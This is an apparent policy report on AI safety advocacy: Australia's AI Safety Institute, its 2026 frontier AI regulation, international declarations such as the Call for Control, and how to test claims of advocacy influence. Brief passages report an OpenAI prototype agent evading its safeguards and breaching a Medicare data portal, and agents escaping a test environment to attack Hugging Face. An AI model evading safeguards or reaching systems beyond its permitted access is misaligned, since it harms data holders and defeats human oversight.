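On 24 March 2025, shortly before a federal election, Australians for AI Safety published an open letter asking the next government to create an Australian AI safety institute and pass an AI Act. The signatories, who included the philosopher Toby Ord, argued that Australians hesitate to use AI because it lacks the kind of safety system that makes people willing to fly. Greg Sadler coordinates the campaign and runs Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that recommends policies with long-term benefits. Senator David Pocock had recommended an institute during a Senate inquiry in 2024, but neither major party took a position, according to the campaign's press release, *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (EIN Presswire, 2025).

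In the same release, the campaigners wrote that participants in Seoul had "committed to" create or expand AI safety institutes, and that Australia was the only signatory that had not established one. The first claim is inaccurate, because the leaders only expressed support for such efforts in the declaration. Sadler also said that Australia had yet to "meet its obligations", although the declaration created no obligations.

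The second claim is nearly right. By March 2025, eight of the 11 signatories had an institute or a similar body, and the exceptions were Australia, Germany and Italy. The claim holds only if the EU's AI Office counts for Germany and Italy, which is defensible. Australia's position was odder than the campaigners made it sound, because it had helped found the international network of institutes without having one itself.

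By May the campaigners were making the stronger claim that Husic had "promised" in Seoul to create an institute. He may have done so in a speech or a meeting, but they didn't quote him, and the declaration contains no such promise. An accurate claim would have been almost as awkward for the government. Australia told other leaders that it supported these institutes but, unlike eight of the 11 signatories, doesn't have one. No minister seems to have disputed the exaggerated claim in public, though any of them could have done so by reading out the relevant clause.

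### A scorecard, new ministers and surveys

Australians for AI Safety launched an election scorecard with the letter so voters could compare parties' and candidates' positions. The campaigners later said that tens of thousands of people had used it, which is a respectable audience for a technical subject but doesn't show that anyone voted differently. The parties' answers may be more useful, because campaigners can quote them after the election.

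Labor won the election, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replaced Husic with Tim Ayres. The letter reached Ayres on 14 May, his first day as industry minister, and the campaigners also sent it to his new assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. The timing was good because a new minister can act on an old promise without admitting that he was slow, and Australia's commitment under the Seoul Declaration still stood after Husic left.

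They also adapted the argument to what the government wanted. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, hoped AI would raise productivity, so the campaigners argued that people won't use AI they don't trust. They cited a KPMG study in which only a third of Australians trusted AI and 78 per cent wanted stronger regulation, according to EIN Presswire's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025). Good Ancestors supplied the detail in a white paper, which also proposed that Australia host the next AI summit. Supporters wrote submissions to inquiries and contacted their members of parliament.

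In a 2024 survey that the campaigners cited, nine in ten Australians supported a new government body to regulate AI. In November 2025, 90 per cent of respondents to a University of Queensland survey said they would trust AI more if Australia had a safety institute working on the risks, and only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to make AI safe. But respondents could approve of a safety body without giving anything up, and neither question measured how much voters cared about the issue compared with housing or health. Michael Noetel, who led the Queensland survey, was also quoted in the campaign's press release. His survey was probably too late to influence the government's decision, which was made the same month.

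### An institute, and no guardrails a week later

Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, 18 months after Seoul and eight months after the letter. It would assess new AI capabilities and guide updates to regulation, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025). Ayres presented it largely in economic terms. In Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*, he said AI adopted "properly and safely" could revitalise industry and boost productivity, much as the campaigners had argued in May. But Chalmers had been talking about productivity before the campaigners did, so the similarity doesn't show that Ayres got the idea from them.

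On its page about the institute, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources referred to "international AI safety agreements" and said the institute would join the international network. This is the closest the government came to acknowledging that earlier declarations were a reason for acting. The reference shows that officials considered Seoul relevant, although officials often cite international commitments for things they have decided to do anyway.

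Sadler claimed credit the same day. In EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), he said "this wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the experts and citizens who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. He may be right, but he had an interest in saying so and offered no evidence from inside the government. The same release lists other supporters of an institute, including the Business Council of Australia and Electronic Frontiers Australia, so a minister could have set one up to please business, with little thought for the letter.

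The campaigners worried about leadership, funding and purpose. Noetel wanted a head who would focus on frontier AI and have credibility in Silicon Valley. Crikey (2025) put the funding at $30 million. The British institute spends £66 million a year, about four times as much even if Australia spent the whole sum in one year.

A week after the announcement, the government published its National AI Plan and stopped work on Husic's mandatory guardrails. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that this gave business what it wanted. Crikey said the decision was out of step with public opinion and relied too much on existing law. Within eight days, the campaigners had won one of their two demands and lost the other.

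That contrast is the most informative part of the case because both demands were in the same letter, and surveys showed strong support for regulation as well as for an institute. If the letter and public opinion had been enough, Australia would have kept the guardrails. The institute was also cheap, the Business Council supported it, and Australia had endorsed such institutes in Seoul. Because all three factors favoured the institute, the contrast can't show how much the declaration contributed. The government may also have announced the institute first to soften criticism of the plan it was about to publish, but that is a guess without internal government papers.

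The institute has since done some of the work its supporters wanted. The Australian and British institutes agreed to share information on frontier models, research new risks and develop good practice in testing, according to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. The agreement also allows staff exchanges, which would help the small Australian institute learn from the much larger British one.

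### The change of policy in July 2026

In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese abandoned the approach of the previous December. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) promised Australian Standards for AI that would build on what the government already expected of data centres. Albanese also set up an Office of AI in his own department. *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?* (Matulionyte, 2026) described the office as key to his plans. He wanted the standards to become law by early 2027, after talks with the states, according to *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (CBA Newsroom, 2026).

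OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until September, so the breach wasn't what persuaded Albanese to legislate in July.

Local politics is a better explanation. Developers would have to provide new power for their data centres, and Albanese refused to weaken copyright law, calling the uncontrolled use of artists' work "theft". SBS reported that Anthropic had lobbied the government for clarity on copyright in exchange for a $21.6 billion investment, which alarmed creative groups. Greenpeace wanted binding rules on energy and water sooner, and other environmental groups called for a moratorium on data centre approvals. These groups had little in common with Good Ancestors, but they made it harder to leave AI companies to voluntary standards.

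In *Television interview*, the presenter asked Albanese whether voters' anxiety had driven the change. He replied, without confirming or denying that it had, that AI was coming anyway and that the government was determined to shape it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, thought the voluntary approach had failed. "It's clear that merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot," she said in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

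### The Medicare breach and the Call for Control

On 18 June, four weeks before the speech, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, a prototype in training, had got around its safeguards. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the agent reached public and non-public files, and that OpenAI's agents also affected other federal and state data stores. The agent took no sensitive personal data, and Albanese later called the direct consequences minor.

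The breach became a political problem because OpenAI was slow to disclose it. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay, and OpenAI apologised.

Albanese signed the Call for Control on 21 September. iTnews dates the disclosure of the breach to late September, and it isn't clear whether he knew about it when he signed. He had other reasons to sign. He was in the US to promote Australia's social media rules and seek a seat on the UN Security Council, and he wanted middle-sized countries to have more say over AI. Information Age reports that he had also called for the US and China to agree a pact on AI like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Its report of the signature mentions no advocacy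 group. His government was already preparing legislation on AI risks, so the Call fit easily with domestic policy.

Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before the breach became public. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice. Its members from both main parties wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety. They also wanted the security agencies to have early access to new models that companies train in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told the committee that his company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the one in June, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

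### The measures of November 2026

On 10 November Albanese and three ministers announced that the AI Standards would include mandatory safety and security rules for any frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an account by an Australian law firm, companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
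- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which began as a modest research body, would provide technical expertise to help it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified people to test models and investigate incidents.

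The same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Existing law had been of little use. Australian police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

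Albanese called Australia a "first mover", but the EU and California already have AI laws. A national regulator dedicated to frontier AI safety would be more unusual.

None of this is law yet. The announcement did not include a draft bill, a starting date, a definition of a frontier AI company or penalty levels. The government expected to give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the standards to parliament in 2027, so the July target of passing them by early 2027 looks optimistic. The committee published its final report in late November, with 46 recommendations, including more money for the institute. It wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside AI companies. It also suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Leaders in Seoul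 had hoped to build this network, and Australian law will rely on it if parliament adopts the suggestion.

### What moved the government

The table compares three decisions and the pressures behind each of them.

| | Institute, November 2025 | Guardrails, December 2025 | Regulator, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Announced | Stopped | Announced, not yet law |
| Relevant text Australia had signed | Support for institutes, in Seoul | Only general language on managing risk | Calls for testing, evaluation and incident reporting |
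| Campaigners' position | In favour | In favour | Had asked for an AI Act in 2025 |
| Business | Business Council in favour | Wanted the work stopped | OpenAI accepted mandatory incident reporting |
| Public opinion | In favour | In favour | In favour, with a backlash over data centres |
| Medicare breach known | No | No | Yes |

Public opinion was favourable in all three cases, so it explains little on its own. It may have mattered more in 2026, when people were objecting to particular data centres as well as answering survey questions. Albanese said in November that AI companies would lose community support without a "social licence", and he thought the recent US midterm elections had shown this.

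Business support fits the decisions better. The government gave business what it wanted in both decisions of 2025, and by November 2026 OpenAI, the company at the centre of the scandal, had accepted mandatory incident reporting, one of the main duties. But OpenAI had agreed to nothing else, so its consent can't explain possible changes to criminal law or a regulator with penalties.

The breach best explains the timing and some of the content. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* presented the regulator as a response to it, and a duty to notify the government rapidly directly addresses OpenAI's delay in doing so. The breach explains independent evaluation less well, since evaluation would not have made OpenAI's email arrive sooner. It also can't explain the decision to legislate, which Albanese had made two months before his government learned of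 the breach. Most likely, the breach turned a plan that the public knew mainly for data centres and copyright into one with strong safety rules.

The ministers said their measures matched the committee's early advice, and Piper Alderman traced each of the six duties to a recommendation in the committee's letter. However, the committee may not have been an independent influence, because ministers may have shaped its advice. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator was worried about interference.

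The November measures and the Call for Control both cover published safety rules, independent evaluation and incident reporting. But none of the main accounts of the announcement mentions the Call, and the government was already working on the legislation before Albanese signed. The measures also differ from what the signatories requested. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, but the ministers said only that companies must allow independent evaluation, without saying when. The signatories also wanted governments to share incident reports with each other, whereas the Australian duty is to notify the federal government. Australia has moved closer to a new law than its co-signatories, which have made agreements and held consultations, but it hasn't yet proposed a pre-release testing law in response to the Call.

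The institute is the strongest case for the Seoul Declaration's influence, but the declaration had no visible effect there for ten months, until the campaigners started to quote it. A minister couldn't dismiss their question as the opinion of a pressure group, because his own government had signed the text. With the declaration, they could also compare Australia with named countries that already had institutes, and keep pressing after Husic left office. They had no such text to quote for an AI Act, and they lost that argument in 2025. The sequence suggests that the campaign and the declaration were more effective together than either would have been alone, though ministers' briefing papers from 2025 would be much better evidence than the order of events.

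When the bill reaches parliament in 2027, campaigners can use Albanese's newer signature in the same way, by asking him whether the bill requires the testing before release that he called for in September. This time they can quote the text accurately, because the text he signed includes the word "mandatory".

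## Whether an advocacy group should back a weak text

Australians for AI Safety made good use of the Seoul Declaration without having written or signed it, so a group doesn't have to support a weak text to benefit from it. When a new declaration comes out, a group can endorse it from outside, co-sign it if the host allows that, criticise it while quoting it back to governments, or reject it and campaign for something stronger. It can combine some of these, though a group that co-signs a text will struggle to call it worthless soon after.

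### Endorsing or co-signing

People who favour backing a weak text usually argue that a first text gives governments something to improve. At the launch of the red lines campaign in September 2025, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society counted the EU's code of practice for AI developers among important first steps, according to ABC Color's *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional para poner límites* (2025). She wanted governments to make such rules global and enforceable, probably through a new international institution that could define limits, monitor compliance and intervene when somebody crossed them.

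In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) made a fuller version of this argument about companies' safety commitments. He called the early ones "a sort of minimum viable product", a software term for a first version just good enough to try out. Because research on AI risk could take decades to mature, he thought companies should publish rough commitments now and revise them as they notice problems. He advised critics to worry less about rigour and to watch how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions.

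His argument fits a company's policy better than a declaration, because a company can revise its policy whenever it likes, though it can also weaken it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Nobody is responsible for revising a declaration. The governments that signed at Bletchley never amended the text, and each later host started a new one on a subject it chose.

Supporters also argue that who signs a text can matter more than what it says. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 although he would have gone "somewhat farther". He thought its drafters had included about as much content as they could without losing signatories. The drafters asked for preparation instead of an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and didn't spell out the full extent of the threat. This is a good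 reason to back a modest text if the signatories are people whose support was in doubt. It would be a stronger reason to back the Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, than the New Delhi declaration, whose 89 endorsers promised almost nothing.

The four civil society organisations that co-signed the Paris Call endorsed the claim that neither states nor companies can manage the risks alone. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), they also agreed that the existing work of policy makers, researchers and companies was a basis for concrete cooperation. Co-signing gives them a reason to ask to join the follow-up work, such as developing a common way to evaluate models. SaferAI has scored 12 companies' safety frameworks and would have useful advice on evaluation.

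The main risk is that an advocacy group lends its credibility to the companies it signs with. A developer accused of doing too little can answer that independent experts signed the same text. This is especially awkward for SaferAI, because it grades some of its co-signatories. Its supporters could reply that nothing in the Paris Call stops it from publishing low scores, and that a company will find it harder to dismiss a complaint from a fellow signatory. That reply depends on SaferAI complaining when companies fail to deliver, and the signatories set no deadline for delivering.

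A group has the most influence just before it signs, when the host still wants its name. In return for signing, it could ask for a date for a first progress report, which would be much easier for the host to accept than a new duty. The French group CeSIA called the text too weak and didn't sign, while SaferAI, also based in France, did. Whether or not they planned it, this may have worked out better than if both had made the same choice, because SaferAI can now ask to take part in the follow-up while CeSIA can criticise it freely.

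### Criticising a text while using it

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded within three days to the Call for Control and the other appeals leaders made at the UN that week. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but added that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and their executives criminally liable, and bar from its market any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

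This approach lets a group encourage leaders who have taken a risk without pretending to be satisfied. But officials may quote the welcome and ignore the demands, or decide that nothing they do will ever be enough. All four of Aguirre's demands go well beyond the Call for Control, and he didn't quote the clause closest to them, on "mandatory pre-deployment testing". A campaigner in one of the 20 signatory states could have asked that state's government to make that clause law.

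Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, kept its response closer to the declaration's text after the Paris summit of February 2025. It welcomed the mention of risks to the integrity of information, but warned that governments hadn't committed to concrete measures, and it proposed seven steps, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. The clause on those risks contains one of the declaration's only two promises about what governments themselves would do.

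Quoting a declaration back to the governments that signed it doesn't always work. Before the New Delhi summit, a petition called *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* reminded governments that at Bletchley they had warned of catastrophic harm and resolved to work together on safety. The petitioners disliked the change in the summits' titles from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". The governments then adopted a declaration without the word "risk". Campaigners in Australia could ask one government about one missing institute, but the petitioners wanted dozens of governments to return to an old concern, and no single minister had to answer them.

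### Rejecting a text for something stronger

AlgorithmWatch would rather see governments enforce existing laws, with the prison terms and large fines that its director, Matthias Spielkamp, proposed in September. According to cash.ch, the group warned of sham solutions that waste time, because companies could carry on undeterred during years of negotiation. This position is attractive because it needs no new signatures and the EU can act on it without American consent.

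Existing law may not cover the cases that caused alarm, though. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. Spielkamp was also thinking of hacking laws, which don't depend on whether a model is on sale. But those laws were of little use after Australia's Medicare breach, so prosecutors elsewhere may find them hard to apply too. AlgorithmWatch's proposal is at least easy to test, because a victim or a campaign group can file a criminal complaint and see what a prosecutor does with it.

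A government can sign the Call for Control and still prosecute companies. Signing conflicts with enforcement only if leaders treat the signature as their whole response, which is what Spielkamp fears.

On 29 September 2026, eight days after the Call, a coalition demanded an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts supported it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. One of them was Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian free-expression group, which reprinted the coalition's text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The coalition wrote, "Voluntary commitments are not enough," and argued that companies return to accelerated development after each warning while governments go on discussing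 future rules.

The coalition also asked investors to stop financing frontier AI, a demand that none of the main declarations includes. It would lift the moratorium only when five conditions were in place:

- independent assessment and certification of models before release
- disclosure of serious incidents, failed tests and spending on safety
- a duty on companies to prevent human rights and environmental harm, backed by criminal liability for executives
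- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

No government has taken up the coalition's demand, and the coalition's definition of frontier AI would make it hard to do so. The definition covers advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm" but includes no test for deciding which models qualify, so a developer could deny that its model does. Supporters of large demands often reply that asking for a moratorium makes mandatory testing look moderate. This may be true, but it needs evidence, such as an official who admits to accepting testing to avoid a stricter measure. Nobody has publicly admitted that about any of the seven declarations.

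### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods, has drafted a treaty that goes further than the declarations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China. Members would ban training any new model that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

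The limit is strict enough to stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could keep using existing models. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so the coalition would check compliance by locating existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and use interviews and whistleblowers to verify compliance.

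Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose some benefits of AI, the US would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and authoritarian governments might gain some opportunities. They also concede, in effect, that the political will "does not yet exist", and they defend the draft mainly as something to have ready when leaders want it. Støre and Stubb put together the Call for Control quickly, which lends that defence some support, though both knew of warnings about human extinction and still chose a much milder text.

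MIRI's plan includes stages that build up to the full agreement, so it doesn't rule out supporting smaller steps. But delay weakens the plan, because as methods improve, developers can get more capable models from the same amount of computing. A computing limit that looks safe today may not be safe in five years.

An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, objects to demands to halt recursive self-improvement. The employee fears that campaigners will end up treating any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, and will block progress in fields such as medicine, but supports laws worldwide against letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight. The moratorium coalition's wording is close to this narrower position, since it would prohibit self-improvement "that could outrun our ability to contain it". Aguirre didn't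 limit his demand in that way. A group that wants something stronger than a declaration might win more allies with the narrow prohibition than with a general halt.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

In 2023 few people would have expected human rights and labour groups to demand a halt to frontier AI, as the Future of Life Institute did. Many of those groups thought that talk of catastrophe distracted governments from people whom AI was already hurting. After the Bletchley summit, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International made this case in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*. They were worried about welfare systems that threaten people's right to social security and facial recognition that exposes them to discrimination. They complained that the summit had promoted an "alarmist narrative" close to the industry's own, with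 no human rights group present.

Nolan and Maryam also objected to the form of the declaration. Amnesty welcomed its references to rights, but they called these lip service because governments hadn't mentioned their duties under human rights law. They pointed out that Britain and the US were meanwhile trying to exclude private companies from the Council of Europe's AI convention, which would be binding. They asked whether the summit was a distraction that produced "performative and non-binding policy" while developers carried on unregulated.

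The two camps have since moved closer, starting before the attacks of summer 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen as endorsers, alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute presents the declaration as one of its own projects, so the list is better evidence that a group concerned with catastrophe had learned to recruit unions than that the unions had changed their priorities.

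By September, human rights bodies were also taking up the concerns of AI safety groups. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned governments and companies of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives" and wanted them to govern frontier models through human rights law, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a stronger AI Security Institute with a basis in law, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. Amnesty had worried in 2023 that the institute would neglect present harms. At the end of September, the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, ran an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

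The agreement is mostly about remedies. Both camps now want binding rules, independent assessment and liability for executives, but they still disagree about which harms deserve the most attention. The moratorium coalition describes fraud, surveillance and lost jobs as established facts, but attributes the warning about humanity's survival to "experts". Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that laws for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today" but consider them far too narrow. They want an American agency that would also deal with market power and surveillance. Some sceptics haven't moved at all. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, though it agrees that such tools can do terrible damage.

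This means a group that rejects a weak text outright would have more allies than it would have had in 2023. It also means a declaration that covers only frontier risk will probably still disappoint many of the organisations that now support a moratorium.

### Do weak texts lead to stronger ones?

Much of the argument over the four options depends on whether governments treat a weak text as a first step or as a substitute for law. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, suspects they treat it as a substitute. When Canada signed the Paris Call, he told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement", but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary rules hadn't worked before. Global News attributed this scepticism to "experts" but quoted no others.

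This worry is reasonable in Canada. The government had just reached another voluntary agreement with AI companies, about the effects of data centres on nearby communities. It had also announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed the Paris Call. An investment that large gives a government a reason to prefer voluntary commitments to penalties, even if it has signed a declaration.

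Summit texts have not grown steadily stronger. The Paris declaration of 2025 dropped most of what ministers had written about danger in Seoul, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called the Paris summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. The change from the Call for Control to the Paris Call was more encouraging, although the wording on independent evaluation became softer.

Voluntary arrangements can also lapse. Mondaq reported that Anthropic hadn't submitted its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and described this as a first for a major model. In November the company signed the Paris Call, promising to support independent evaluation. Whether it submits its next major model will be a small but useful test of that promise.

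None of this proves that a declaration has ever replaced a law. The evidence would be stronger if a minister answered a demand for legislation by pointing to a signature, or if a government signed a text and then dropped a bill it was preparing for the same purpose. A bill whose official explanation cites a declaration would support the opposite view. Comparing signatories with similar countries that didn't sign would also help. If Britain passes a testing law before Canada does, the Paris Call probably didn't decide the outcome in either country.

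According to Hyperdimensional, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although other researchers questioned how rigorous the study was. People who accept METR's finding can believe that weak texts lead to stronger ones and still reject them as too slow, since three years passed between Bletchley and the Paris Call.

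### Is an agreement without the US and China worth having?

Neither the US nor China signed the declarations of autumn 2026, and Scher and colleagues would expect little from an agreement that leaves them out. They estimate that if the US stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Guterres said that the countries most advanced in AI should agree on common guardrails, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Trump had called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" just before Guterres spoke.

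LaForge and Orr argue in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) that other countries have more influence than this suggests, because AI companies want customers there. They propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. Aguirre's demand to exclude unsafe companies relies on the same pressure, and Australia plans to impose safety rules on any frontier company that operates there. LaForge and Orr also wrote at the end of October that more than 30 leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency. If they meant the Call for Control, it had gained at least nine names since its launch.

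Countries can use market access to control what companies sell, but it is much less useful for slowing what those companies develop. A company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without selling it in Europe, and the July attack came from a test, not from a product. Countries could require safeguards during development as a condition of selling anything, as Australia intends to, but their inspectors would then need access to laboratories in California. A group that wants a halt to superintelligence therefore has good reason to focus first on the American and Chinese governments. A group that wants testing and incident reports can get much of what it wants from middle-sized countries.

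Some supporters also hope that a text without the US and China will draw them in later, but there is little evidence for this. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) interpreted China's signature in Paris as a chance to assert leadership while the US stayed away. The US signed a year later in New Delhi, but only after the text had moved towards its position. According to The Straits Times, the two countries also pledged further talks on AI safety the day before Støre and Stubb launched their appeal, so they can talk without it.

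The companies' conduct would be more telling. If a developer changes its testing for all customers because of a rule in Australia or the EU, an agreement between such countries has real force. The agreement has less force than its supporters hope if the developer withholds the product there instead. This could easily happen, since Meta kept some of its models out of the EU in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to arrive at the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, with a shared safety agenda and clear red lines. If those countries set a common condition for market access, that would be much better evidence for LaForge and Orr's view than another list of signatories.

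## How to test the claim that advocacy secured a signature

A campaigner who says "we got the government to sign" is claiming that, without the campaign, the government would not have signed or would have signed much later. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the claim has to rest on indirect evidence, much of it from people with an interest in the answer.

Groups need results to show their donors and supporters, so they announce successes and rarely mention unanswered letters. Governments seldom name the people who persuaded them. A minister would rather present a decision as her own, and an official who admits that a lobby group suggested a paragraph invites questions about who else had that access. Groups with good private contacts may also keep quiet, because officials might stop meeting them if they boasted. The public credit a group claims or receives may therefore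 not reflect its influence.

Several causes also act at once. In the ten weeks before the Call for Control, governments had to think about the Hugging Face attack, the warnings from company heads, the approaching UN week and the demands of campaigners. Alarming events make governments more likely to sign, but they also bring campaigners new members and press coverage. A campaign can therefore grow just before a signature without having caused it.

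Medical researchers use randomised trials to establish cause. Welle and Punton (2015), in *Process Tracing in Impact Evaluation*, doubted that such trials are the best way to find out whether a campaign contributed to a change of policy. A trial would need dozens of similar governments, randomly assigned to face a campaign or not. With one government and one decision, a researcher has to work from evidence about how that decision was made.

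### Process tracing and its tests

Process tracing is a method of testing a causal claim about a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence" selected with particular questions and hypotheses in mind. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps to tell one explanation from another. The researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what emails, meetings, drafts or dates to expect if each were true, and looks for them.

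Collier describes four tests, which he adapted from the political scientist Andrew Bennett, who built on categories Stephen Van Evera published in 1997.

Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing doesn't prove it. One hoop test for the claim that a group persuaded a government to sign is whether the government heard from the group before it decided. The open letter that British unions and others sent Sunak in October 2023 fails this test for the Bletchley Declaration, because it came out two days before the summit.

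Passing a smoking-gun test makes an explanation much more credible, but an explanation that fails may still be true. A briefing note in which officials recommend signing because a group's proposal convinced them would be a smoking gun, but most influence probably leaves no such note.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible but neither confirms nor eliminates it. For example, a declaration might contain a phrase that also appears in a group's report. "Doubly decisive" evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Following Bennett, Collier says that a single piece of evidence rarely does this in social science, though several pieces together sometimes can.

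The same fact can count as a different test depending on what the researcher assumes. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which one suspect in a violent killing is a timid man. If a timid man could never kill so violently, the suspect fails a hoop test and is ruled out. If a timid man is only unlikely to do so, his timidity is a straw in the wind and he remains a suspect. The value of shared wording in a declaration as evidence likewise depends on how common the wording is. "Independent evaluation" is a common phrase that proves almost nothing, but an odd definition that nobody else had used would be close to a smoking gun.

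In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. Sunak may have called the Bletchley summit both because experts alarmed him and because he wanted Britain to lead on AI. Proof of his ambition would weaken the claim that the experts were decisive, but not the claim that they helped. Campaigners often announce that their work was decisive when they only have good evidence that it helped.

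### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't describe any real campaign. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that a campaign was decisive in getting a government to sign. That makes the odds 30 to 70. For each new piece of evidence, she asks how likely she would be to find it if the campaign was decisive, and how likely if it wasn't. She divides the first figure by the second and multiplies the odds by the result:

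new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if decisive ÷ chance of the evidence if not)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Each row below starts again from 30%.

| Evidence | How many times as likely if the campaign was decisive | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister met the group a month before signing | 2 | 60 to 70 | 46% |
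| An internal note recommends signing and cites the group's proposal | 10 | 300 to 70 | 81% |
| The group claims credit in a press release | 1.06 | 32 to 70 | 31% |
| The government releases its full correspondence and the group isn't in it | One third | 10 to 70 | 13% |

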